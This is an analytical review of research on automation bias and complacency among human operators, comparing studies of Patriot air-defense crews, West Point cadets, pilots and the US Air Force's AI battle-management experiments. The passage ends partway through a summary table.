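The word "complacency" can add little to an explanation of an incident. In May 2015, British track workers near Doncaster had a near miss while walking along a line with trains running. According to Aerossurance, the whole team agreed that complacency was a factor. But Aerossurance also reports that they had made the walk earlier without stopping the trains, that nothing had gone wrong, and that they assumed the same would be true after lunch. Those facts explain the decision fairly well, and "complacency" adds mostly disapproval. Rail investigators who looked at track-worker accidents and incidents back to 2005 listed "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75 percent of them. That figure could mean that complacency is very common, or that investigators use the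 word too readily.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) answered the charge in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*. They defended the three concepts in the title, which Dekker and colleagues had also dismissed as folk models. They cited a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure each concept through behavior, physiology and people's own reports. They also argued that the concepts are distinct from performance, which answers the complaint about circularity. If a researcher can measure an operator's trust before anything goes wrong, the measurement may fail to predict the error, and that failure would count against the theory.

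Complacency is not one of their three concepts, and the same defense works for it only if someone measures checking separately from the errors that follow. Eye movements can provide that measure. For example, air traffic controllers seemed to look at their radar less when they had an aid, though even that finding does not show that they looked less than they should have. In the laboratory, then, the reply largely answers Dekker and Hollnagel but not Moray and Inagaki. An investigator with no record of where a crew was looking finds both criticisms harder to answer.

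Recent writers have refined the concept without settling this question. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people follow an aid without consulting accessible evidence against it, from strong automation bias, in which they know about the evidence and follow the aid anyway. They associate the weak form with negligence, but skipping a check is negligent only if the check was worth making, and judging that requires something like Moray and Inagaki's calculation. The strong form avoids this problem because the operator already knows about the evidence. If a crew sees good evidence that a track is friendly but fires because the computer identifies it as hostile, the time needed for a check can't excuse the decision.

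Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object more broadly to treating people as unreliable components. In their view, systems mostly work because people adapt to conditions that the designers did not foresee. They describe anesthetic teams whose new monitors were so awkward that technicians had to relabel the channels and rearrange the display before each procedure, producing what the teams came to call the "normal" screen. If Patriot crews make similar adjustments, a count of their errors gives a one-sided picture of their work, because a shootdown leads to an inquiry but a wrong label that an operator corrects may go unrecorded.

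### Crews that do as they are told

The students in the 1999 study knew that their aid could fail and that their gauges could not, whereas a soldier may learn nearly the opposite. Hawley reports that the Army encouraged Patriot crews to trust the system without question, and Horowitz and Kahn attribute the 2003 losses partly to an organizational practice of defaulting to the automated settings. A soldier who accepts the computer's label under those conditions does what the students did, but perhaps for a different reason. Kahn and colleagues (2026) generally regard overreliance as human error, except when operating procedures require people to carry out the computer's recommendations uncritically.

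A dispute about Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to help identify suspected combatants, shows why the exception matters. Some commentators blamed automation bias after reports that analysts approved Lavender's suggestions within seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that if the analysts had no reasonable time to verify a target, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use or misuse of the system. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of such quick approvals were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. The two accounts differ on the facts, but in both, someone senior to the analyst made the important decision.

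Procedures also present operators with a dilemma. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, points out that people can go wrong by following a procedure when they needed to depart from it, or by departing from it unsuccessfully. A Patriot crew that holds its fire against the rules might save a friendly aircraft or let a missile through. Participants in the 1999 experiment faced no such dilemma, because their instructions allowed them to check the aid against the gauges.

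Training may not solve the problem. Hollnagel and Dekker distinguish training that stretches people's abilities from training that limits them to what the system requires. Their example of missing training is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots did not know about the software that forced the nose down in two fatal accidents. An air-defense school could make automation bias worse by adding hours of instruction that drill crews to act on what the screen shows. To reduce the bias, training has to teach crews when to doubt the computer and leave them free to act on that doubt.

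The objection from procedures also has limits. An order that makes automatic mode the default does not forbid anyone to examine a track, and a rule that permits a shot does not necessarily require it. If a crew had discretion and did not use it, automation bias remains a possible explanation. Even where the rule left no discretion, the officers who wrote it may have trusted the computer too much, and retraining the crew would not fix that.

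### Where the predictions differ

If knowledge makes trained crews less prone to automation bias, they should reject more wrong labels than novices do without also rejecting more correct ones. They should do this even on busy days, when the attentional model predicts more mistakes.

If crews already check about as often as they should, we would expect them to look harder at tracks they may fire on and at kinds of track the computer has mislabeled before, and less hard when a check would take time they don't have. A long run without failures could reasonably make them check less at first, because it is evidence that the computer is reliable. But their checking should then settle at a level the true failure rate justifies. On the attentional account, it can fall below that level and keep falling for as long as no failures occur.

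If procedures cause the errors, the same people with the same computer should behave differently as soon as the rules change. An order to confirm every hostile label against a second source, with time allowed for the check, should prevent most of the errors whether the crew is busy or idle. If the cause is attention, crews will follow the order on quiet days but confirm labels without really checking them when the screen fills up.

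If Dekker and Hollnagel's charge is right, then once an inquiry has established what the displays showed, how long the crew had and what the rules required, calling the crew complacent should not help anyone predict which crew will make the next mistake. The charge would be false if how often crews check their tracks, measured before any accident, predicted which crews later made mistakes.

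## Students, cadets and trained operators compared

A few studies help to test whether knowledge protects trained crews from automation bias. They gave the same task and aid to professionals and novices, or to more and less experienced professionals, but they differ in what they count as expertise. A soldier may have military training, the habits and general instruction that everyone in uniform receives. He or she may also have skill at the task, such as telling one aircraft from another, or knowledge of how a particular aid fails, such as which kinds of track Patriot tends to mislabel. A veteran Patriot operator could have all three, whereas a newly commissioned infantry officer has only military training.

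### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test. In May 2025 they gave cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point the aircraft-identification survey that Horowitz and Kahn had given to the public in 2022. The cadets were all taking a compulsory course in international relations, so the sample was not limited to those who had chosen technical subjects. The course director emailed 529 of them, offering bonus points worth 0.1 percent of the course total, and 236 completed the survey, in a median time of 12 minutes. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

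As before, participants judged from the wings and tail whether an airplane was friendly, usually received a second opinion, and could then change their answer. Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only when the advice came from an algorithm, and only in the five easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to tell whether the airplane was friendly. They counted an error of commission when a participant switched to the wrong answer on the algorithm's advice. The survey could not measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice moved straight on to the next airplane.

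The cadets made such errors less than half as often as the public, with 20 in 516 rounds (3.9 percent) compared with 143 in 1,592 (9.0 percent). The cadets' rate was also less than half the public's in a regression that adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The adjusted rates were 8.3 percent for the cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3), and the intervals do not overlap.

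### What the percentages are shares of

The adjusted rates are about twice the raw ones, mainly because they have a different denominator. Each participant had five easier rounds, and four of the survey's nine conditions involved an algorithm, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easier rounds with an algorithm's advice. The actual figure of 516 is close to that, so it must include rounds in which the advice was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. If half the advice was wrong, the cadets' 20 errors come to 7.8 percent of the rounds in which they could have made one, and the public's 143 come to 18.0 percent, which almost exactly match the adjusted rates.

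| Measure | Cadets | Public | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% | All easier rounds with an algorithm's advice |
| The same, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% | Easier rounds in which that advice was wrong |
| "Rejected" correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% | All easier rounds with an algorithm's advice |

For anyone who wants to know what happens when an aid is wrong, 8 and 18 percent are the figures to use.

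The last row is much less informative than it looks. Kahn and colleagues treat it as a measure of algorithm aversion and conclude that whatever makes cadets less prone to automation bias does not make them more willing to accept good advice. They say the analysis covers cases in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer, but the counts do not fit that description. The cadets' 44.4 percent represents 229 rounds. If about 258 rounds had correct advice, cadets would have rejected it nearly nine times in ten. Yet cadets identified 77 percent of the airplanes correctly during practice, so their first answers should have matched most of the correct advice.

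The counts make sense only if "aversion" includes everyone who kept their first answer after receiving correct advice, even those whose first answer was right. A cadet who answers "friendly", is told "friendly" and sticks with "friendly" has not rejected the advice. The paper acknowledges that its measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer, but counting these cases as aversion is a larger problem. Because of it, we can infer almost nothing from the similar figures of 44.4 and 45.1 percent about whether the cadets were too skeptical. It also undermines the paper's finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups.

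The experiment therefore supports half of the critics' prediction. Cadets accepted wrong advice less often, but we do not know whether they also rejected more of the correct advice they needed.

### Military training or a better eye for airplanes?

During practice, the public identified 52 percent of the airplanes correctly, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, while the cadets identified 77 percent. The cadets therefore had much better reasons to keep their own answers. If everyone believed the algorithm was right 80 percent of the time, a typical cadet who disagreed with it should expect to be right about 46 percent of the time, and a typical member of the public about 21 percent. The cadet would lose little by keeping the original answer, but the member of the public would do better to switch. Two people with identical attitudes to computers could therefore behave as differently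 as the cadets and the public did.

The error rates may even understate the difference between the groups, because wrong advice can make people abandon a right answer only if they had one. If first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice contradicted a right answer about 200 times for the cadets and about 410 times for the public. On that assumption, the cadets gave up a right answer about a tenth of the time and the public about a third. These estimates are rough because the easier rounds, unlike the practice rounds, had a time limit and partly hidden features. But they suggest that people who could see why their answer was right were unlikely to give it up because of wrong advice.

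The cadets still did better after the regression adjusted for practice scores, but five two-choice questions are a poor measure of skill. Guessing alone would make scores vary almost as much as the public's did, so most of that variation was probably luck. Adjusting for such a noisy measure leaves much of the real difference in skill unaccounted for, and that difference then appears in the regression as an effect of being at West Point.

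Kahn and colleagues suggest that education about AI helped the cadets, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets did know more about AI, with about 14 percent answering both quiz questions correctly, compared with 0.3 percent of the original 9,000 respondents. But in the regression, a person's background in AI did not predict errors. That analysis tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found, in which reliance peaks among people who know a little. Even so, the result gives no reason to think that a general course on AI would protect a Patriot crew from automation bias.

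The cadets also responded more to the survey's description of the adviser. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or algorithm, was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. The matched public sample switched about equally often in both cases. Calibrated reliance requires responding to evidence of testing, but the label in this survey was uninformative because advisers with either description were wrong equally often. Soldiers in an air-defense unit who adjust their reliance to official descriptions will be well calibrated only if the descriptions are accurate, and Hawley's account of Patriot suggests that they may not be.

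Several other differences could have contributed to the gap. The cadets all attended one American academy, whereas the public sample came from nine countries, and the regression did not adjust for country. The cadets were also surveyed three years later, in 2025, so they had had more time to see AI make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that matching wings and tails does not depend on technology. That is true of the pictures, but the adviser was an "AI algorithm", so experience with AI could still have affected the results.

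The cadets were not operators either. They were students of about 22 or 23 whom the Army would later commission as second lieutenants. Their task was short and unfamiliar, and mistakes had no consequences. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers and with officers further into their careers.

### Choosing between a person and a machine

*Confiance et biais d’automatisation* (Marchand, Maille and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups with military training but different levels of experience. One group was 37 French student pilots, averaging 24 years old, who knew about air missions only in theory. The other was 37 pilots and navigators from fighter squadrons, averaging 38, who had flown real close air support missions (attacks on ground targets near friendly troops).

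Participants imagined they were flying such a mission. On each of 64 trials, they saw two aerial images of different places that both fitted the target's description. One image came from a human controller on the ground and the other from an autonomous drone with AI. A label stated each source's reliability as 20, 50, 70 or 90 percent, and participants had five seconds to choose an image.

When the two labels were equal, the experts chose the human over the AI in 71 percent of trials, and the students did so in 60 percent. The experts' preference was clear, but the difference between the groups could have been due to chance (p = 0.08). Based on earlier research, Marchand and colleagues had expected the older, more expert group to favor the AI in these trials. When the labels differed, both groups mostly chose the source with the higher label, as the table shows.

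| Which source had the higher reliability label | Experts who chose that source | Students who chose that source |
|---|---|---|
| Human controller | 89% | 76% |
| AI drone | 72% | 63% |

The experts followed the labels more consistently overall, although on its own the difference in the bottom row was not statistically significant.

Marchand and colleagues conclude that automation bias was absent, but their experiment could not have detected it in the sense used here, because participants had no evidence of their own to neglect. The researchers deliberately matched the images so that neither looked like the better choice, and there was no correct answer. Choosing the human was a harmless preference when the labels were equal, but it could be a mistake when the AI had the higher label. In that case the experts still chose the human 28 percent of the time, which resembles algorithm aversion,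 and the students did so slightly more often.

It is also unclear why the experts differed from the students. They were about 14 years older, and Marchand and colleagues note that they may have taken the risks of the mission more seriously. They also had real experience of this kind of mission, in which controllers guide pilots from the ground, whereas the AI drone belonged to a future combat system. They may have favored the kind of adviser they knew. A Patriot operator with years at the console knows the computer at least as well as the people at battalion, so the same preference might lead that operator to favor the computer.

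*Leading the Convoy* studied a similar conflict between automated and human advice. It compared 126 undergraduates (average age 19) with 29 members of special operations forces (average age 38). Participants chose a route for a convoy when an automated tool recommended one route and a human adviser another. They could also take a route that neither recommended, and a significantly larger share of the military group did so (p = 0.011). A smaller share of the military group followed the automated tool, but that difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.11).

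The military group also found the situation less risky and rated their workload lower, at 32 on average compared with the students' 46. If heavy workload pushes people toward an aid, as the attentional model holds, experience might protect the military group partly by making the task easier. But the comparison concerns whose advice people took, and taking no advice helps only if people choose a better route without it.

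Other people with military ties behaved differently on a similar task, so military experience evidently does not produce the same attitude to machines everywhere. *Leading the Convoy* borrowed its design from an experiment by Joseph Lyons and Charlene Stokes with 40 participants from an air base. Their average age was 36, and about 40 percent were military. According to Marchand and colleagues, these participants chose the automated tool more often as the risk increased.

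### Experienced pilots and wrong aids

Better evidence comes from professionals whose aid was wrong and who had good information contradicting it. In a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots faced an engine fire with an automated checklist that wrongly called for shutting down the engine that was not burning. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75 percent of these pilots followed the checklist, although other cockpit indicators contradicted it. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25 percent made the same mistake.

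Unlike the 1999 student experiment, this study had a comparison group for errors of commission, and the error was three times as common with the automated checklist. This is good evidence that professional training does not remove the effect, but we can't tell whether training reduces it because no novices took part.

In later simulator trials that Aviation Today described, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, although researchers had just reminded them of five other indicators they could check. The trials had no unaided group, and pilots have good reason to take a fire warning seriously, but these pilots had the skill to read the other indicators.

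In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, whose instruments appear on computer screens. The pilots flew simulated flights in which they could make errors of both omission and commission. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the more experienced pilots were more likely to make errors of omission. The attentional model predicts this. However, researchers cannot assign experience at random, and more experienced pilots also differ from less experienced ones in age and in the aircraft they learned on.

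Holding the pilots accountable for their performance made no significant difference. But when Mosier and colleagues looked back through the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable had checked the automation against other cues more often and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this does not show that feeling accountable makes pilots more careful.

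When the pilots explained their decisions afterward, they also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. Expertise may contribute to this mistake, because a person has to know what normally accompanies an engine fire to imagine having seen it. Because of such errors, investigators should not rely only on an operator's memory to establish what was on the screen.

In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, wrong advice from a computer made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, and the least experienced seemed the most likely to follow it. Jovchevski and colleagues contrast this with the pilot finding to warn against generalizing about experience.

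The two results conflict less if skill mainly protects against errors of commission. When a computer labels a mammogram, an expert can compare the label with their own reading, and the better that reading is, the more likely they are to notice a conflict. When the aid stays silent, the expert has no occasion to use that skill. In the 2000 study, warnings about automation bias also protected mainly against errors of commission. If this explanation is right, the West Point experiment measured the kind of error that skill does most to prevent, and a Patriot crew's skill would help it less in automatic mode than in semi-automatic mode.

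### What operators trust and what they do

An air-defense school might try to find the operators who need help by asking them how much they trust the computer. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested whether such answers predict behavior. The participants were 17 US Army aviators who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours. They did four tasks at once on a computer, much as the students did in 1999: tracking a target, monitoring a system, handling communications and managing resources. They could hand any task over to automation, either on their own initiative or by accepting a prompt that appeared when their performance slipped.

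The aviators completed one questionnaire about their general trust in automation at the start, and another about their trust in this system after each of four five-minute trials. Those with more general trust also reported more trust in the system, but neither score predicted how much they used it. Their use depended more on what they were doing. They switched the automation on most often for tracking and resource management, which need constant adjustment, and accepted more prompts when their workload was high.

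The aviators also used the automation about equally whether it was 70 or 90 percent reliable. Equal use could still be well calibrated, because the right amount of reliance depends on how well a person would do without the aid. Greater use of the automation was associated with better scores, and Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both versions good enough. The analysis measured how long the automation was on, not how often the aviators caught its failures, so it cannot show whether they relied on it too much.

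A study of 17 people can easily miss a real link between trust and use, but the West Point results also suggest that people who report more trust don't necessarily rely more on AI. The cadets scored slightly higher than the public on trust in AI, averaging 0.61 compared with 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet they followed wrong advice less than half as often. Trust questionnaires alone are therefore a poor way to decide which operators are safe.

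Flight hours did not predict the aviators' scores either. The aviators were experienced pilots but had only just learned these tasks, so the study provides little evidence about operators at their own consoles.

In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues tested 22 Army drone operators in a more familiar setting, the Army's own flight simulator. The operators averaged about six years of experience. During a 60-minute search mission, a new aid reported the locations of enemy vehicles, and the operators had to confirm or deny each report. Ten percent of the reports were false for half the operators, and 30 percent were false for the rest.

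Operators with the more accurate aid did not score it significantly higher on either of two standard trust questionnaires. They did rate it as more consistent and were readier to believe it over themselves when unsure, but those were single questions among many, so the differences could be due to chance. The pandemic also kept Wilson and colleagues from recruiting the 34 people they had planned for. Still, after an hour of checking an aid's reports, experienced operators' ratings only faintly reflected that one version raised three times as many false alarms as the other. Crews cannot count on learning an aid's failure rate just by using it, especially if failures are much rarer than in this study.

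### Which kind of expertise protects?

The studies of aviators and drone operators did not compare groups with different expertise. The other main comparisons varied the three kinds of expertise as follows.

| Comparison | Military training | Skill at the task | Knowledge of how the aid fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues: cadets and public | Differed | Differed | Not varied |
| *Leading the Convoy*: special operations forces and undergraduates | Differed | Probably differed | Not varied |
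| Marchand and colleagues: operational and student pilots | Both groups had it | Differed | Not varied |
| Mosier and colleagues: more and less experienced pilots | Not varied | Probably differed | May have differed |

These studies do not show that military training itself protects against automation bias. Groups that differed in military training also differed in skill or age, and the cadets' greater skill at recognizing airplanes could explain much of their advantage. Training may still help in ways these studies did not isolate, for example by teaching people to stay calm or to follow a checking procedure. But an air-defense unit should not assume that being soldiers will make its crews resist a wrong label.

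There is better evidence that skill at the task protects people, but only against errors of commission. The West Point and radiology results both suggest that people who can judge the evidence for themselves are less likely to accept a wrong answer. The pilot results show that this protection is incomplete, and the pilots' errors of omission suggest that long experience may even make people more likely to miss a problem when the automation gives no alert. Skill also helps only when there is enough evidence to judge. A cadet in an easier round could check three features of an airplane, whereas a Patriot operator may have only a speed, a height and a missing transponder reply. If that evidence fits a friendly aircraft and a missile equally well, an expert cannot do much more with it than a novice.

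Knowing how the particular aid fails is the most promising protection and the least tested. A general warning is not enough, since Skitka's students had one in 1999 and still followed most of the bad advice. Seeing the aid fail during training helped in the small 2008 process-control experiment, but none of the comparisons in the table deliberately varied such knowledge among trained operators. The reason to expect a benefit is mostly practical, in that a crew that knows where the computer tends to fail can concentrate its checks there.

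None of these studies compares qualified air defenders with novices on the same tracks and with the same aid. Researchers have tested Patriot officers, but on how the order of evidence affects their judgments. A comparison with novices could not separate the effects of skill from those of military training, so an experiment using only qualified operators would be more useful. Half of them, chosen at random, would learn which kinds of track the computer mislabels. In each half, some would then work with the computer's labels and others without them. The test would include wrong labels, correct labels and threats that the computer never reports. If the instruction worked, the operators who received it would accept fewer wrong labels without rejecting more correct ones. Their performance on the unreported threats would show whether they had also learned to look for threats without an alert from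 the computer.

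## From desktop tasks to real consoles and field exercises

An experiment comparing qualified Patriot operators with and without the computer's labels could take place on a laptop, at a Patriot simulator or in the field, and the choice might change the result. The existing evidence comes from settings that vary in realism, and researchers have measured automation bias best in the least realistic ones. These are desktop tasks, such as the 1999 gauge task and the West Point survey. Next in order of realism are simulated command posts, which imitate a military decision on an ordinary computer, and then real consoles, which can display simulated tracks. In an operational test, soldiers try out new equipment or software under conditions close to actual use. A live exercise adds real aircraft and other units.

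### The realism that matters

Lifelike equipment does not necessarily change how people perform. *The Impact of Training Context on Performance in Simulator Based Aviation Training* describes an experiment at the US Air Force Research Laboratory in which pilots flew simulated missions, including bombing runs and defense against surface-to-air missiles, with and without a seat that moved. The motion made no significant difference in 13 of 18 comparisons, and pilots did significantly worse with it in four and better in one. If motion matters so little to flying, exactly copying a Patriot shelter's seats and switches is unlikely to have much effect on how crews judge a track.

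For automation bias, psychological fidelity depends on reproducing the conditions that determine whether people check the aid and what they learn when they do. These conditions include whether they can check at all, how long a check takes, how clear the evidence is, and how much other work they have to attend to.

A task that looks more military can still be less like air defense in its workload. The West Point cadets judged aircraft and had nothing else to do, whereas the students in the 1999 experiment monitored gauges while doing a demanding joystick task, which is closer to work in a busy shelter. In both experiments, participants only had to look at the same screen to check the aid.

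Patriot operators have many competing tasks. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, including crew members, trainers and evaluators, for *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*. The soldiers tended to see "double-hatting", in which one operator both manages the system's settings and controls its fire, as inevitable. Operators may also have to fix faults, send reports and process orders while identifying tracks.

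Ambiguous evidence makes a larger difference, because it can change which answer is right. In the 1999 experiment, a contrary gauge reading proved that the aid was wrong, but contrary evidence about an aircraft can leave the computer's label probably right. Suppose that 95 percent of the tracks a computer labels hostile are hostile, so the odds are 19 to 1. Suppose also that friendly aircraft fly along a corridor reserved for friendly traffic four times as often as hostile ones do. If the operator sees the aircraft in that corridor, the odds fall to just under 5 to 1, or an 83 percent chance that the track is hostile. An operator who agrees with the computer here has weighed the evidence correctly, although 83 percent may not be enough to justify firing.

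This calculation assumes that the computer did not already use the corridor to assign the label. If it did, an operator who reads the same position off the screen learns little new. To check the label usefully, the operator then needs a separate source, such as a controller who knows the flight plan, and contacting one takes longer than glancing at a gauge.

Researchers can reproduce much of this without a Patriot shelter. Graves and colleagues built and validated a desktop training module that introduces less experienced Patriot crew members to the reasoning experts use in engagement decisions. An experiment on automation bias could use similar problems on desktop computers, as long as some of the evidence was ambiguous and the operators had other work to do.

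### A simulated targeting task

The experiment that Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman published in 2007 resembled military work more closely than the gauge tasks did. Eighteen people did a simulated "sensor to shooter" task, in which they decided which friendly unit should engage which enemy target, while also doing a secondary task. They had four kinds of automated support, one of which only organized the relevant information, while the other three helped to varying degrees with the decision. The support was correct 80 percent of the time in one condition and 60 percent in the other.

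Participants decided faster with the automation than without it when it was right. The more accurate version's errors harmed decisions more when it helped with the decision than when it only organized information. The less accurate version's errors harmed decisions with both types of support.

A likely explanation is that people who receive organized information still have to compare the options and may notice a mistake as they do. A recommendation lets them skip the comparison. On a Patriot screen, a track's speed and height are information, whereas a hostile label is much closer to a recommendation. Rovira and colleagues advised that if designers cannot guarantee fully reliable decision automation, they should give users information support or other tools for inspecting the raw data.

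This result extends the laboratory finding to a task with a military decision and competing work. But participants chose how to attack known enemies rather than deciding whether an aircraft was an enemy, and they could work out the correct answers from the display. Even the better version failed one time in five, far more often than a crew would expect of a system in service. The experiment gives some reason to expect that wrong advice will impair a crew's decisions, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

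### Patriot officers at Patriot simulators

The experiments that best matched the people and equipment of air defense tested whether the order in which officers receive information changes their judgment, which is a different bias from automation bias. Leonard Adelman, who also ran the 1993 air-defense experiment with an expert system, studied this question with Terry Bresnick. Psychologists already knew that order could matter in much simpler tasks. In 1946, Solomon Asch found that people formed a better impression of someone when a list of traits began with "intelligent" and ended with "envious" than when the list was reversed.

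Adelman and Bresnick examined how the order of information affects Patriot officers' judgments in a journal article, *Examining the effect of information sequence on Patriot air defense officers' judgments* (1992), and described an experiment on the Patriot simulators at Fort Bliss in *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence* (1995). Under certain conditions, officers who received the same information in a different order identified tracks differently and took different engagement actions. This result agreed with theoretical predictions about how operators process information.

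The order of information therefore affects Patriot officers using realistic equipment, but the direction of the effect depends on the situation. Adelman reported in a talk on this research, *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, that officers working alone and in pairs could reinterpret the same information when its order changed. Earlier information had more influence (a primacy effect) when they could explain away the latest item; otherwise, the latest item had more influence (a recency effect).

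For example, if an aircraft follows a friendly corridor and then fails to answer an IFF query, an officer who already thinks it is friendly can blame a faulty transponder. If the failed query comes first, the officer may suspect that the aircraft is hostile and later interpret its use of the corridor as an attempt to pass as friendly.

The same process could contribute to automation bias. A hostile label that appears early might lead an officer to explain away later evidence that the aircraft is friendly. This would be an error of commission by someone who was paying full attention, so reminders to check the screen would not prevent it. But the researchers varied the order of information rather than the accuracy of an aid, so their results don't show that a wrong label has this effect. Adelman and Bresnick planned to study whether changing the display could remove the bias they had found.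 A display that presents the evidence for and against a label together would be worth testing as a remedy for both that bias and automation bias.

The research also shows why even the direction of a laboratory effect may not carry over. If people in a simple task always gave more weight to the latest item, a researcher could correctly infer that order matters to Patriot officers, but would make the wrong prediction for cases in which the officers could explain that item away.

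### When a test goes off-script

Operational tests provide evidence from soldiers using the actual system. Hawley writes that some of the kinds of incidents seen in 2003 had occurred in operational tests between the 1991 Gulf War and that year's shootdowns. They still occurred in later tests of Patriot software upgrades, particularly when events went "off-script" and operators faced situations they had not seen before or explicitly trained for.

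By the time of the later tests, the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong. It had added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators how to query the system to confirm or reject its classifications. It had also added oversight of engagement decisions. If Hawley is right, these measures did not protect crews well enough in unfamiliar situations. This suggests that teaching crews how the computer fails has limited benefit, since they may learn to recognize the failures they are taught but not new ones.

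Hawley's statement, however, is weak evidence of automation bias. He does not say how many incidents or tests there were, or what the crews could see. An incident "of the sort" that occurred in 2003 might involve a crew accepting a wrong label, but it might also involve a misunderstood order or operating mode. The software was also new to the operators. People do worse in situations they have never trained for even without an automated aid, so a rise in errors when a test departs from its script does not establish that the aid caused them.

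Patriot soldiers seemed fairly unconcerned about automation bias. Drzymala and colleagues asked them to rank eight problems by how much damage each could do to a mission, from 1 for the least to 8 for the most. Automation bias averaged 3.0, and its most common score was 1. An incomplete understanding of how the system works averaged 6.9. Most of the soldiers said they would not simply go along with the computer because the Army constantly emphasized the consequences of automation bias in firing decisions.

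People sometimes misjudge their own biases, and soldiers who have heard repeatedly that a mistake is dangerous may be reluctant to say they would make it. Highly experienced soldiers were more cautious and said operators might still rely too much on the system in other ways. Warrant officers who specialize in air-defense systems ranked automation bias as a greater concern than other groups did, but the groups were too small for a meaningful statistical comparison.

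The low ranking may also partly reflect how the researchers categorized the problems. An operator who doesn't know that a maintenance fault can impair the system's ability to identify threats may accept a wrong label because nothing about it looks suspicious. Soldiers could classify that as automation bias or as poor understanding of the system. Drzymala and colleagues concluded that poor understanding can lead to automation bias. The soldiers' answers are compatible with Hawley's account, since crews might resist the computer's mistakes in situations they have practiced and accept them in situations they do not understand.

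### The Air Force's AI experiments

In 2025 and 2026, the US Department of the Air Force tested AI tools with working battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an air battle. The main series of tests, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), concerns planning rather than identifying aircraft. The tools made some mistakes, so the series could still show whether military operators catch a computer's errors.

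In the second DASH, held in July 2025, seven teams built tools to help operators choose a weapon for an identified target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the organizers compared the speed, quantity and quality of crews' work with and without the tools. The tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds and were about as accurate as humans. Two of them each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

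The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes a less enthusiastic participant, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force. He recalled that an algorithm took about eight seconds to generate ten options, while operators took 16 minutes to generate three, but said that not all of the algorithm's options were viable. As an example of what it could miss, he described a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. He expected that people would have to check such plans for the foreseeable future.

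To measure automation bias, the organizers would have had to count how often operators adopted the invalid plans, but the published results do not include this figure. They also report how long a machine needs to generate options, but not how long a person needs to check them. An operator who spent ten seconds on each of 6,000 solutions would need nearly 17 hours. In practice, operators would look at only a few, so the result would depend heavily on how the software ranked the solutions and whether operators could recognize a bad plan near the top.

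The third DASH, later in 2025, included operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People working without the tools took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans met that standard. A crew that accepted everything this tool proposed would have produced better plans overall than the unaided crews did, just as the students in 1999 would have done fairly well by always following their aid. But the average doesn't show whether crews would catch the 3 percent of plans that fell short.

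The human figure of 48 percent also reflects unusually difficult conditions, which make it a poor estimate of how well operators plan in their own jobs. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team behind the experiments, said the organizers had deliberately given operators unfamiliar problems and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare capabilities. The participants worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual data and had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing material. The developers of the best tool had carefully prepared the same material for their software.

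Henley also reports that operators' trust in the tools grew during the experiment. One operator, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the plans as "about 80% solutions" that provided a starting point. That is a sensible way to use an imperfect aid. But we cannot tell from the growth in trust whether the operators found the faults in those plans, and the studies of aviators and cadets give little reason to infer reliance from trust.

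The accounts of the 2026 experiments have the same gap. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, reports that early results from a larger experiment in May indicated much faster decisions, though analysis was still under way. The latest DASH put a member of the Space Force in charge of a crew that worked with Air Force battle managers. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reports that researchers collected workload data and that the organizers found the two services faced similar demands. Lower workload might give operators more time to check the computer, but they could use that time for something else.

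The table lists what each study measured, in order from the least to the most realistic equipment or setting. The Air Force experiments come last because they involved working crews, although they used simulated problems.

| Evidence | Setting | Did it measure reliance on wrong output? |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Desktop survey | Yes, as switches to a wrong answer |
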